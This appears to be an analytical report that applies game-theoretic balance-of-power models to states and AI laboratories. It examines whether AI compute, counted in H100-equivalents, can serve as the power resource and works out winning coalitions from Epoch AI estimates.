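# What counts as power in balance-of-power models of AI actors

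## What a balance-of-power model requires of a power resource

In international relations, a balance of power is a distribution of strength in which no one state can dominate, because the states it threatens can combine against it. The idea is old, but political scientists have also modeled it mathematically since the middle of the twentieth century, using game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A typical model gives each state a single number for its power and uses these numbers to calculate which groups of states could defeat the rest, which could hold out against the rest, and which states survive.

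Writers on AI have begun to use the same language. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a state that leads in AI development, uses AI to speed up further development, and gains a massive technological advantage. Its rivals might take military action to prevent this concentration of power. A related paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), proposes "balance of power guarantees", which would keep any state from getting too far ahead of the others in overall AI capabilities. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) models two rival nations that each build up national power in AI. Each new kind of capacity arrives after its own delay, and an arms race may follow if the nations start basing decisions on their relative power.

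"Overall AI capabilities" and "national power in AI" name a quantity without specifying its units. The units could be computing capacity, trained models, skilled researchers, data, capital, or control of a step in chip manufacturing. Whether any of these is suitable depends on how a formal model uses the quantity.

What counts as power also depends on who the players are. An AI actor is a state, company or laboratory that a model treats as a single player. Game theory does not require players to be governments. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, answered the common complaint that it does by citing one model that split each Cold War superpower into three players (its government, its voters and its military-industrial complex) and another that included multinational corporations. He wrote that the modeller can choose the players. A model could therefore include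 the Chinese government, Microsoft and a laboratory such as Anthropic as players.

That freedom has two limits. First, each player has to act as a single agent, an assumption that is already questionable for a state. O'Neill cites work on when competing domestic groups produce a policy that looks as if a single actor had chosen it, and the same question arises for a laboratory that depends on a larger company for its chips. Second, the players must not overlap. If the model credits the United States with all the chips on its territory, it cannot also credit an American company with some of those chips as a separate player, because it would count them twice.

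Power has many ingredients, but a balance-of-power model has to measure it with one number because the model compares coalitions. Suppose one side has more chips and the other has more researchers. We can't determine which side wins without specifying how many researchers make up for a missing chip, and that rate lets us combine the two quantities into one.

### The Niou–Ordeshook model

Models differ in how much the number matters. In a model by Selten and Mayberry, which O'Neill describes, two countries buy weapons and then divide a prize in proportion to the force each holds, so a slightly larger arsenal brings a slightly larger share. The model of the political scientists Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook is much more sensitive to small differences, which makes it useful for seeing what a power resource has to be like.

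Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, assumed that national leaders want more resources but put their countries' survival first. They also assumed that before leaders join an alliance or start a war, they consider what others could do to them in the resulting situation. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989), in *Basic elements of a model and definitions of stability*, a chapter of the book that grew out of this work, reduced the game's structure to one explicit rule, that any player can overcome a weaker one.

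The notation is short. S is the set of actors, numbered 1 to n. Each actor i holds an amount rᵢ of the resource, and r is the whole list of holdings. R is the total. For a coalition C, which is any group of actors, r(C) is the sum of its members' holdings. Four of the numbered assumptions restrict what r can be:

- A1: the total R is constant, so whatever one actor gains, others lose.
- A2: the resource is divisible and transferable. An actor can hand over any amount of it, and the new holder can use it as well as the old one did.
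- A4: information is complete. Everyone knows all the holdings and the rules, and knows that everyone else knows them.
- A6: when two coalitions fight, the one with the larger sum wins and absorbs the holdings of the loser.

A6 is the strongest of these assumptions. Under it, a coalition with 101 units always beats a coalition with 100 and takes everything. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) makes a milder assumption in a model of two states that bargain over territory, where the balance of power is the probability p that the first state would win a war. If the whole territory is worth 1 and fighting costs the first state c, its expected payoff from war is p − c. If it cares only about expected territory, it will fight when p − c is more than the share it already has. A small lead in resources therefore raises p only slightly, and may change nothing if the gain does not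 cover the cost of fighting. Under A6, the same lead can decide who survives. An error in measuring power therefore matters far more in the Niou–Ordeshook model, at least when coalitions are close to equal.

Niou and Ordeshook concede that no single commodity measures a state's capability, a mild form of the older complaint that power has no common currency. The resource r in their model is a stand-in for capability. This is reasonable when the aim is to find out whether a system of selfish states can be stable at all. It is more of a problem when someone wants to enter real holdings into the model, because the answer then depends on which stand-in they chose.

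### Winning coalitions and survival

A winning coalition is a group that can defeat all the other actors combined. Under A6, it must hold more than half of the total (r(C) > R/2). A minimal winning coalition is a winning coalition that stops winning if any one member leaves. An actor is essential if it belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition, and inessential otherwise. An inessential actor can belong to winning coalitions, but each of them would still win without it.

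The main result about survival is that all actors survive if and only if all of them are essential.

Suppose five actors V, W, X, Y and Z have holdings of 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40. The total is 300, so a coalition needs more than 150 to win. V cannot win alone, but it can win with any one of the others, since even V and Y have 160. The other four have 180 together and can win without V, but if any one of them leaves, the remaining three have at most 140 and lose. The five minimal winning coalitions are therefore the four pairs that include V and the coalition of the other four actors. Every actor belongs to at least one of these coalitions, so every actor is essential.

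An essential actor can survive a threat by giving resources to one of the actors threatening it. Suppose V and W, which together hold 170 units, threaten to attack Z and divide its 40. Z can immediately offer V 30 units. If V accepts, the holdings become (150, 50, 50, 40, 10), and V has exactly half of the total.

V has good reason to accept, because Z is offering 150 without a fight and that is the most V could hope to get from the attack. W looks ahead, so it would never have helped V past 150, since an actor with more than half the total can defeat everyone else at once, including its former ally.

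Z has lost three quarters of its holding but survived, and it has good reason to think the bargain will hold. The four smaller actors together have 150, which is not more than half the total, so they cannot take anything from V. V could win with any one partner, but it would only act to gain resources. Any gain would give V more than half the total and let it defeat its partner next, so no one will join it.

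This is why Niou and Ordeshook distinguish two kinds of stability. In the weaker kind, no country's existence is in danger. In the stronger kind, no country's resources are in danger either. The original distribution (120, 50, 50, 40, 40) has only the weaker kind, but the system has both after the transfer.

If four actors hold 50, 50, 50 and 10 units, the total is 160 and a coalition needs more than 80 to win. Any two large actors have 100 and win, while a large actor and the small one have only 60. The small actor is inessential because no winning coalition needs it. It also can't save itself by transferring resources, since raising a large actor to half of the total would take 30 units and it has only 10. A large actor threatened by the other two could transfer 30 units to one of them and survive with 20.

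An actor is essential if its holding ever turns a losing coalition into a winning one, and its share of the resource is a poor guide to whether it does. Suppose the small actor's holding rises from 10 to 49 while the others stay at 50. The total is now 199, so any two of the actors with 50 still have a majority, but a pair that includes the smallest does not. The smallest actor remains inessential with almost a quarter of the resource, while Z was essential with 40 units out of 300.

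The theorem's harsh conclusion about inessential actors can be disputed. Horowitz (2001), in *The Balance of Power*, used another game-theoretic model to argue that whether such actors are safe depends on what a threatened country needs to be safe. If the country must itself be a crucial partner in the coalition that deters the attack, only members of minimal winning coalitions are guaranteed safety. If it only needs some coalition to be available to deter the attack, whether or not it contributes anything that matters, countries outside every minimal winning coalition are also safe and do not even lose resources. The difference seems to depend on whether other actors would defend a country whose help they do not need. This is an open question for AI actors, and it matters because many states hold very little of any of the candidate resources.

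### Blocking coalitions

A blocking coalition is a group whose opposition prevents all the others together from winning. If the coalition is C, the others hold R − r(C). They fail to win when R − r(C) ≤ R/2, or equivalently when r(C) ≥ R/2. C wins when r(C) > R/2. So when holdings add up and the threshold is one half, a coalition blocks exactly when it wins, except in a tie, when it blocks but does not win.

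Z's rescue created a tie. With (150, 50, 50, 40, 10), V has 150 and the other four have 150 together, so each side can block the other and neither wins. But a tie requires exact equality, and measured quantities are rarely exactly equal.

Powell reports an argument from the earlier literature that more states and a more even distribution of power mean more potential blocking coalitions against any state's bid for hegemony, and so less war. He leaves the argument aside because his own model has only two states. In the additive model with a threshold of one half, the number of blocking coalitions does not depend on how evenly power is distributed. If there are no ties, either a coalition wins or the actors outside it do, so exactly half of all coalitions win, and those same coalitions can block. With five actors, that is 16 of the 32 coalitions, counting the empty one.

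The argument can still be right if it is about coalitions that could stop the strongest actor. Only a coalition of all four other actors could stop V, which holds 120 units. If each of the five actors held 60 units, any three of the others, or all four, could stop a bid by one actor, which makes five possible coalitions. A single defection would make the defence fail in the first case but might not in the second.

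A second consequence is that a small holder can never block alone, because blocking takes at least half of the total. This depends on the threshold as well as on the fact that holdings add up. In an assembly that needs more than two thirds of the votes to act, a third of the votes is enough to block, but war under A6 has no such supermajority rule.

Yet some proposals for AI would give small holders the power to block alone. The simplest mutual veto in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* would let each bloc of participating states disable much of the other blocs' computing capacity for AI, through a kind of operating licence for the chips. States that lag behind could use this veto as leverage to press the leaders to slow down or share technology, perhaps without ever exercising it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* likewise considers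 chips configured so that a large new training run needs the approval of several states. Under such a scheme, a bloc with a tenth of the world's chips could block because of an agreement and the hardware that enforces it, not because of its share of the chips. Anyone who says that a small holder can block alone must therefore be assuming either a different source of power or a different rule for combining holdings.

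### How fast the resource changes hands

In Z's rescue, V went from 120 units to 150 in a single step, and W had no chance to act in between. This matters a good deal in the model that Wagner (1986) built in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*.

In his game, actors move in sequence, and no outside authority enforces their agreements. He found that systems with a constant total can be stable with two to five actors, and that three is, in a well-defined sense, the most stable number. He also found that a greater ability to make binding agreements may make the system less stable. This is contrary to much of the literature on cooperation, but less surprising given that a victim in this game is protected by its attackers' readiness to betray each other.

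Suppose three actors hold 100 units each, and K and L attack M. M fights K and leaves L unopposed. Robert Powell and Emerson Niou each pointed out to Wagner that, if the rules allow transfers, M can end the war by giving L 50 units, just enough to bring L to half of the total. M loses less this way than by fighting on, and L will also prefer it if it would rather gain peacefully.

Wagner accepted the reasoning but added the condition that K must have no opportunity to respond to M's voluntary transfer. Suppose M delivers the 50 units in instalments. After the first 20, L holds 120, K holds 100 and M holds 80. K can then offer to call off its own attack and join M against L, which gives the two of them 180 units against 120. M prefers this to giving up another 30, and K prefers it to letting L hold half, so M never delivers the rest.

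M survives either way, but on different terms and with a different protector. Without the instant transfer, what M has left at the end of Wagner's model depends on how quickly an unopposed attacker can absorb the victim's resources relative to how quickly the other actors can turn their own resources on a new target. Wagner called the exact form of this result somewhat artificial, but he stood by the general point that states cannot stop their allies from profiting from the division of a victim, and that this helps to preserve the victim's independence. He suggested that the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany was perhaps an example.

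The list r leaves out how quickly a power resource can be transferred. Two resources might have the same holders with the same amounts, yet one can be transferred in an afternoon while the other takes years to ship, install and learn to use. If the transfer is fast, a threatened actor can settle matters before anyone reacts. A slow transfer gives its rivals time to make a counter-offer, and any agreement that depends on the transfer has to survive the whole delivery period.

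### Four tests for a power resource

The assumptions imply four tests that a candidate for r must pass. Real resources will pass some of them only partly, and it helps to know how the model goes wrong when a resource fails one.

A resource is additive if a coalition's holding equals the sum of its members' holdings. All the claims above about majorities assume additivity. If two allies hold copies of the same thing, together they have no more than either has alone. If each holds one part of something that only works whole, together they have much more than the sum of the parts' separate values. In both cases r(C) is wrong even though the individual holdings are correct, so A6 compares the wrong numbers.

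A resource is transferable if its holder can hand it over, or an attacker can seize it, in any amount, and the new holder can then use it. If the resource comes only in blocks of 40, a rescue that requires Z to give V exactly 30 units is impossible, because giving 40 would take V to 160 and let it absorb everyone. Seizure may also fail where a gift succeeds. If the resource is worthless without its old owner's cooperation, an attacker can deprive a rival of it but cannot grow by conquest, and half of A6 no longer holds.

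Transferring power can also expose an actor to further demands, because it gives up the same units that defend it. Z's transfer was safe only because it brought V to exactly half and so removed the threat of a second demand. When the parties cannot reach that point, a concession also weakens the actor's position in later bargaining. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, examines the general case of bargaining over things that add to the parties' future bargaining strength.

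A resource is conserved if one actor's gain in a transfer is another's loss, so that the total stays fixed. Copying breaks this because the giver keeps what it gives. Suppose Z gives V a copy of 30 units and keeps all 40 of its own. V has 150 as before, but the total has risen to 330 and half of it is now 165, so V is short of half and the threat remains. To bring V to half by copying, Z would have to copy 60 units, because each unit copied also raises the target by half a unit, but Z has only 40 to copy. Z is therefore less safe if it copies the 30 units than if it transfers them, even though copying leaves it with more.

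Growth can also break conservation, even without any transfer between actors. If all holdings grow at the same rate, the coalitions stay the same, but if one actor's holding grows faster, it can exceed half of the total without taking anything from the others. Horowitz lists economic growth among the factors that may cause the balance-of-power mechanism to fail, and Powell calls the fixed distribution of power a significant limitation of his model.

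A resource is observable if rivals can estimate an actor's holding closely enough to know which coalitions would win. This condition is weaker than A4, which requires exact knowledge, and weaker than perfect information in game theory, where each player also knows every move the others have already made. But a balance-of-power model is hard to build without some such knowledge. Even in Powell's model, where states go to war because they are uncertain about each other, they are uncertain only about the other side's willingness to use force, and both know the balance of power.

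The accuracy that rivals need when estimating an actor's holding depends on how the resource is distributed as well as on the resource itself. An estimate that is good enough for a lopsided distribution may be useless for a nearly equal one. With (120, 50, 50, 40, 40), rivals who know the other four holdings could put Z's at any figure above 20 and below 60 and still arrive at the same list of winning coalitions. With (50, 50, 50, 49), an error of two units, or about one per cent of the total, can change the list. The actor with 49 is inessential, but if it had 51, it would belong to every winning pair, and the other three could win without it only by all joining together.

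## Compute as a unit of power

Compute (the capacity of specialised chips to train and run AI models) is the candidate for r that looks most like the resource in the Niou–Ordeshook model. A chip sits in one place and has one owner. It cannot work on two tasks at once, and an owner who ships it abroad no longer has it.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the best-known case for compute as a lever over AI, citing four properties. Large-scale AI is detectable because it often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. Hardware is excludable, meaning that its holder can keep others from using it, which is much harder with data, algorithms or trained models. Computing power is quantifiable, and a few firms dominate several key steps of chip production. The paper was about what governments could regulate, but the first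 three properties come close to the tests for a power resource, which must be visible to rivals, leave one holder when transferred to another, and be measurable.

The paper also said that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". Later attempts to count the world's chips suggest that this is harder than the paper claimed.

### Converting chips to H100-equivalents

Chips differ too much in performance for a plain count to measure computing power. The research organisation Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents, or H100e, after the Nvidia processor that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the method divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each rated at about 2.3 times an H100, equal about 2.3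 million H100e. The other ratios below are calculated from the chip counts and totals in Epoch AI's dataset.

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia (for China) | 0.15 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.35 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.3 |
| TPUv7 | Google | 2.3 |

Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it is based on specifications on paper. It leaves out memory, among other things. To answer a request, a chip has to read the model's learned numbers and the text so far from memory, and a fast processor sits idle if the memory is too slow or too small. A large model also runs on many chips at once, which depend on the links between them. According to *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older Epoch AI study, chip speed doubled about every 2.3 years while memory capacity and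 bandwidth doubled about every four, so rated speed has tended to grow faster than memory.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposed an index that also counts memory and chip-to-chip communication. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once during inference, the running of a finished model, when each request has a long history already in memory. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the results, reports that one Nvidia GB300 is worth eight H200s on this index, though its lead in peak 8-bit speed is far smaller. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, made up about half of the world's peak compute in mid-2026 but 73 per cent of its inference capacity.

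If a single actor owned every Blackwell chip, it would hold about half of the total compute measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), enough to block the others but perhaps not to win. Measured by the new inference index, it could defeat everyone else combined. The inference index is also imperfect because it leaves out software maturity. When Epoch AI tested it on a model called Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half of the predicted throughput.

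Compute comparisons can also depend on the number format, coarser or finer, at which chips are rated. Epoch AI argues that the choice rarely changes the ratios, because chip speed usually rises in proportion as the format gets coarser. Blackwell chips are an exception when compared with chips that gain nothing from the 4-bit format. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 times as much 2026-produced AI compute as China if Blackwell chips are rated at 8 bits, and 49 times as much if they are rated at 4 bits.

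Even the rated speed of Huawei's chips is uncertain. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) found 16-bit ratings for the Ascend 910B ranging from 280 to 400 trillion operations a second. It found no published 8-bit rating for the 910C, so it assumed twice the 16-bit rating. Analysts also disagree about how many chips Huawei made. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 of the 910C and the broker Bernstein projected 350,000, while the US Commerce Department put the total for all Ascend chips at 200,000, perhaps counting only those made entirely in China. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* leaned towards SemiAnalysis because its figures were more detailed, and estimated 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 450,000 to 620,000. But Bernstein's figures, which include another 350,000 of the 910B, would give only about 390,000 H100e at the same conversion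 rates, so the interval does not cover the full range of the sources' estimates.

Rated speed also overstates what a developer can get out of Chinese chips. Epoch AI describes the chips' software as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them. This is good evidence of a shortfall, but it doesn't show how large the shortfall is.

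### Pooling chips for many copies and for one training run

Whether compute is additive depends on what a coalition does with it. If two allies want to run as many copies of a model as possible, each can run copies on its own chips, and the total is close to the sum because the sites don't have to exchange anything while the copies work. A little capacity is lost, since a site needs enough linked chips to hold at least one whole copy and any left over may go unused. So r(C) is nearly right for a workforce of AI agents.

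A single large training run is different because its parts have to keep exchanging results. Usually, each group of chips holds the whole model, processes its own portion of the data, and calculates a small correction to every number in the model. The groups average their corrections and update the model before starting the next step, so they all have to wait for the slowest group's corrections.

Suppose a site working alone takes 40 seconds per step to train a model with a trillion parameters. Two such sites could split the calculation and finish it in 20 seconds, but they would then have to exchange corrections to the model. At two bytes per parameter, each site must send two terabytes, which takes 16 seconds over a link that carries one terabit a second. Doubling the chips therefore shortens the step by only a tenth, to 36 seconds, and the pair works at 56 per cent of the efficiency of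 a single site of the same total size. A link ten times faster would raise that to 93 per cent. Engineers can hide part of the delay by sending some corrections while the chips are still calculating others. They can also let each site take many steps between exchanges, but the copies of the model then drift apart and each step may improve the model less.

Mixing chip types causes a similar loss. A hundred H100s provide about 100 H100e, and so do 130 Ascend 910Cs. If every chip in the combined pool gets an equal share of the work, the H100s sit idle until the Ascends finish, and the pool delivers 177 H100e instead of 200. If the other chips were much slower than the Ascends, the H100s would do better alone. Giving faster chips a larger share recovers most of the loss, but it requires writing and maintaining software that trains one model on two unrelated kinds of hardware.

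How well actors can pool their compute can determine which coalition wins. Suppose the same five actors, with 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units, each keep their chips at one site and compete to train the largest model. If holdings add, the four smaller actors have 180 units together and beat V. If they cannot pool at all, the right aggregation rule is the maximum, so their coalition is worth only 50 and V defeats them all without an ally. To win, the four need to pool at better than two-thirds efficiency, so they would lose over the slow link in the example and win over the fast one.

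There is little public evidence on where real systems fall. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model on chips in several data centres, so the technique works at least for one owner with one kind of chip and a private network. This is the easiest case, and a coalition of rival states or companies would have none of those advantages. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data-centre services company Introl, describes a Chinese network switched on in December 2025 that connects 40 cities and supposedly achieves 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. If that held for training frontier models, China could use its scattered chips almost as if they were at one site. But the figure is second-hand from a vendor, and it would need an independent test on a large training run before anyone relied on it.

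### Diminishing returns

The capability of a coalition's best model grows more slowly than the coalition's compute. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls roughly as a power of the compute used in training. If E is the part of the error that training can remove and C is the compute, then E = kC^(−α), where k and α are constants and α is small. If α is 0.05, each doubling of C removes about 3.4 per cent of the remaining E, but each doubling takes twice as many additional chips as the one before. If capability is measured by −ln E, it equals α ln C plus a constant, so it rises with the logarithm of compute. A common explanation is that a model learns frequent patterns early and must then process ever more data to encounter the rare ones. The power law describes average error, and success on a particular task can still jump over a narrow range of compute.

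Capability is therefore not proportional to compute. An actor that goes from 10 units of compute to 20 gains as much capability as one that goes from 50 to 100. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, if both countries put the same fraction of their chips into their largest training run, the United States would be about fifteen months ahead. Copying model weights could shorten that lead. The number of copies of a model that a country can run is proportional to its chips, so the United States could still run about seven times as many as China.

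Entering the logarithm of each actor's compute as r would be a mistake. In the five-actor example, V and W hold 170 of 300 units and win. Their natural logarithms add up to 8.7 out of 20.0, which is less than half, so the same coalition would lose. The result would also depend on the unit, because counting in thousands of chips subtracts the same constant from every actor's logarithm. Coalition members pool their chips, so the logarithm has to be taken after adding up their compute. This doesn't change who wins, because the coalition with more compute also has the larger logarithm.

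Diminishing returns do change how much a win is worth. Under A6, even a one per cent lead takes everything, but when training compute grows fivefold a year, such a lead amounts to about two days of growth. It is hard to see why two days should decide who survives. Powell's assumption that a small lead slightly raises the chance of winning suits compute better when the contest is over model quality.

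### Handing compute over

Compute comes in small units, so an actor can hand over almost any amount of it, and the giver loses what the receiver gains, unlike with things that can be copied. But the transfer may be too slow. Z's rescue depends on delivering 30 units to V before anyone reacts, and at least three things can delay a delivery of chips.

Access to compute can depend on government permission. In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence for exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that China had by then imported H20s with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. Washington lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip itself. Either government could stop the transfer, whatever the buyer and seller wanted. Gerut's *Encrypted texts reveal how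 Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Nvidia was restarting production of the more powerful H200 for Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

The receiver also needs a building for the chips and electricity to run them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that buildings at the campus Huawei is constructing in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, take about two years on average from the start of the shell to operation at roughly full capacity. Its forecast for one new building allows three months just to fit out the servers. The site supplies 170 megawatts to equipment rated at 81,000 H100e, or about two kilowatts per H100e. An actor with empty, powered halls could take delivery in months, while one without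 them could own the chips for a long time before they added to its strength.

Seizing chips raises the same difficulties, since a conqueror would have to keep the buildings and power supply intact and retain the technicians, or move the hardware and set it up again elsewhere.

Access to compute can change hands much faster than the chips themselves. Fortune (2025) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build models on Nvidia chips there, and planned to bring the models home. Renting chips in another country is generally legal under US export controls, subject to some screening. But the owner of rented chips can switch them off. If Z lent V its 30 units, V would return to 120 as soon as Z withdrew them, so a loan gives V less reason than a gift to call off an attack.

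A1 requires a constant total, but the total amount of compute is growing, even though any one transfer conserves it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock above 15 million H100e in January 2026. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, over the year to mid-2026, the stock in 8-bit terms grew by a factor of 2.6 and inference capacity by a factor of 4.6. An actor that began that year with 60 per cent of the H100e, and neither bought nor gave away any, would have ended it with 23 per cent. Using a year-old list of holdings may therefore lead to the wrong winning coalitions, even if every entry was once correct.

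### Seeing what rivals hold

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI used satellite images to track the Horinger campus from October 2023, when the land was cleared. In June 2025 analysts judged the first building operational, partly because coloured smears around its cooling fans showed that the blades were turning. By August 2026 they counted three working buildings. They excluded one zone of the campus from the count because it lacked the cooling that AI work requires.

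But satellite images show cooling equipment, not chips. Epoch AI estimates a site's electrical power from its cooling, then its compute from that power, using company disclosures and assumptions about the type and efficiency of its chips. If the chips at Horinger delivered twice as much compute per watt as Epoch AI assumes, the site's compute would be double the estimated 81,000 H100e, but the satellite images would look the same.

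Compute can also be estimated from sales records. Nvidia publishes its revenue, which can be divided by estimated prices to give a number of chips. This can work quite well. For the period to October 2025, the model by You and colleagues estimated Nvidia's Blackwell shipments outside China at about 2.5 million, and the company's chief executive said three million. Other designers disclose less. In January 2026 the same team revised its assumptions about when each generation of Google's chips had shipped, which raised its estimate of their compute by 36 per cent but the number of chips by only 5 per cent. Sales also include chips that have not yet been installed in a data centre.

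Both routes work worst for China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese systems they can verify as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and information about the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. Some of the uncounted computing hardware is in China illegally.

Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate rests on two calculations. The first uses indictments and press investigations of chips that middlemen allegedly diverted from legitimate supply chains to smugglers. These cases total almost 300,000 H100e. In the largest, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI adjusts the total down for false allegations and up for undetected cases, which gives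 a median of about 530,000. The second calculation multiplies the number of vendors in the Chinese grey market by the volume each one sells, which gives a median of about 700,000.

The largest unknown in the calculation from indictments and press reports is the fraction of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI puts this at 10 to 80 per cent in its main text, with a median of about 25, though a note to the same report gives 10 to 60. The figure is largely a judgement, informed by analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud and by the observation that catching a repeat smuggler reveals earlier shipments. The grey-market calculation is at least as uncertain, because errors in the number of vendors and in the volume per vendor compound.

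Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* built on that figure, and Epoch AI reports ChinaTalk's cumulative total as 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI also took the outline of its own grey-market calculation from CNAS. Customs data provide a more independent but partial check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit trade, found further diverted chips in six months of government records and believes its count is almost certainly too low.

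Since 300,000 H100e is about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself, China's recorded holdings were around 1.2 million. Adding the smuggled chips brings the total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million, with smuggled chips making up between a fifth and more than half. A rival therefore has to plan for a total that might be nearly twice the low estimate. A chip that Nvidia shipped to Malaysia but that ended up in China also creates two errors, making Malaysia's holdings look too large and China's too small.

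Whether that much uncertainty defeats the observability test depends on how much compute the other actors hold. Epoch AI's median estimate of its share is roughly 3 per cent of the world's compute, so the interval runs from a little over 1 per cent to about 7. When one country hosts 72 per cent of the total, moving six points among the others changes no winning coalition. In a system as evenly divided as the earlier one with holdings of 50, 50, 50 and 49, a shift of that size could make the smallest actor essential or the largest one dispensable.

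## Computing capacity counted by owner, user and host country

By the end of 2025 Amazon had installed about 700,000 of its Trainium2 chips at a campus in Indiana, and the AI lab Anthropic was apparently the main or only user. Amazon owns the chips, Anthropic trains and runs its models on them, and the United States hosts them. A balance-of-power model has to credit each chip to one holder, and all three have some claim to be that holder.

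Epoch AI has published separate estimates of computing capacity by owner, user and host country. It doesn't work out coalitions from them, so all the coalition results below are this report's calculations from its figures.

### Counting by user

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute, owned or rented, five American developers had in December 2025 for research, training and running their models. The five include Meta Superintelligence Labs, which is Meta's AI division, and SpaceXAI, the former xAI, which SpaceX bought.

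| Developer | Median (thousand H100e) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 10% |

The medians add up to 6,127 thousand, so a coalition needs at least 3,064 thousand, just over half, to win. OpenAI and DeepMind have 3,326 thousand together. No other pair wins, and the closest, OpenAI with Anthropic, has 2,933 thousand. The three smaller laboratories have only 2,801 thousand between them, but any two of them win if either OpenAI or DeepMind joins. There are seven minimal winning coalitions:

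- OpenAI and DeepMind
- OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta
- OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI
- OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI
- DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta
- DeepMind, Anthropic and SpaceXAI
- DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

The same coalitions would win if OpenAI and DeepMind had two votes each, the others had one each, and a majority required four of the seven votes. SpaceXAI therefore has the same voting power as Anthropic, with about half the chips. With the others at their medians, this would hold for any SpaceXAI total between about 354,000 and 1.14 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives SpaceXAI 635,000 instead of 615,000, which doesn't change the result.

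All five laboratories are essential, but they do not matter equally. The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf applied to weighted voting in the 1960s, measures the difference. An actor is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. An actor's index is the number of winning coalitions, minimal or not, to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all actors.

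OpenAI is critical to eight coalitions. It can join DeepMind alone (one coalition), DeepMind and one smaller laboratory (three), two smaller laboratories (three) or all three smaller laboratories (one). DeepMind is critical to eight in the same way. Anthropic is critical to four, in which it joins one of the two leaders and either Meta or SpaceXAI. Meta and SpaceXAI are also critical to four each. The counts add up to 28, so the index is 2/7 for OpenAI and DeepMind and 1/7 for each of the others.

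The index is best read as a rough guide to how often an actor's choice of side would matter. It gives every coalition the same weight, which is a strong assumption about companies that compete with some rivals and rent chips from others. The Niou–Ordeshook theorem about survival does not use the index, because it depends only on whether an actor is essential.

The minimal winning coalitions can stay the same even when holdings change considerably. A year earlier, Epoch AI's median estimates were 420,000 H100e for DeepMind, 384,000 for OpenAI, 248,000 for Meta's AI division, 209,000 for Anthropic and 203,000 for SpaceXAI. During 2025 the total more than quadrupled, OpenAI overtook DeepMind and Anthropic overtook Meta, but the seven minimal winning coalitions were the same at both dates.

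### How far the estimates can be wrong

DeepMind's figure is one of the least certain. Epoch AI starts with all the AI chips Google owns, subtracts those not yet running, and estimates what fraction of the rest serves DeepMind. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. But that half includes some of DeepMind's own work, because business customers use its Gemini models through Google Cloud, and the other half powers advertising and search as well as DeepMind. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share of the running chips at 32 to 67 per cent and says the estimate involves significant guesswork.

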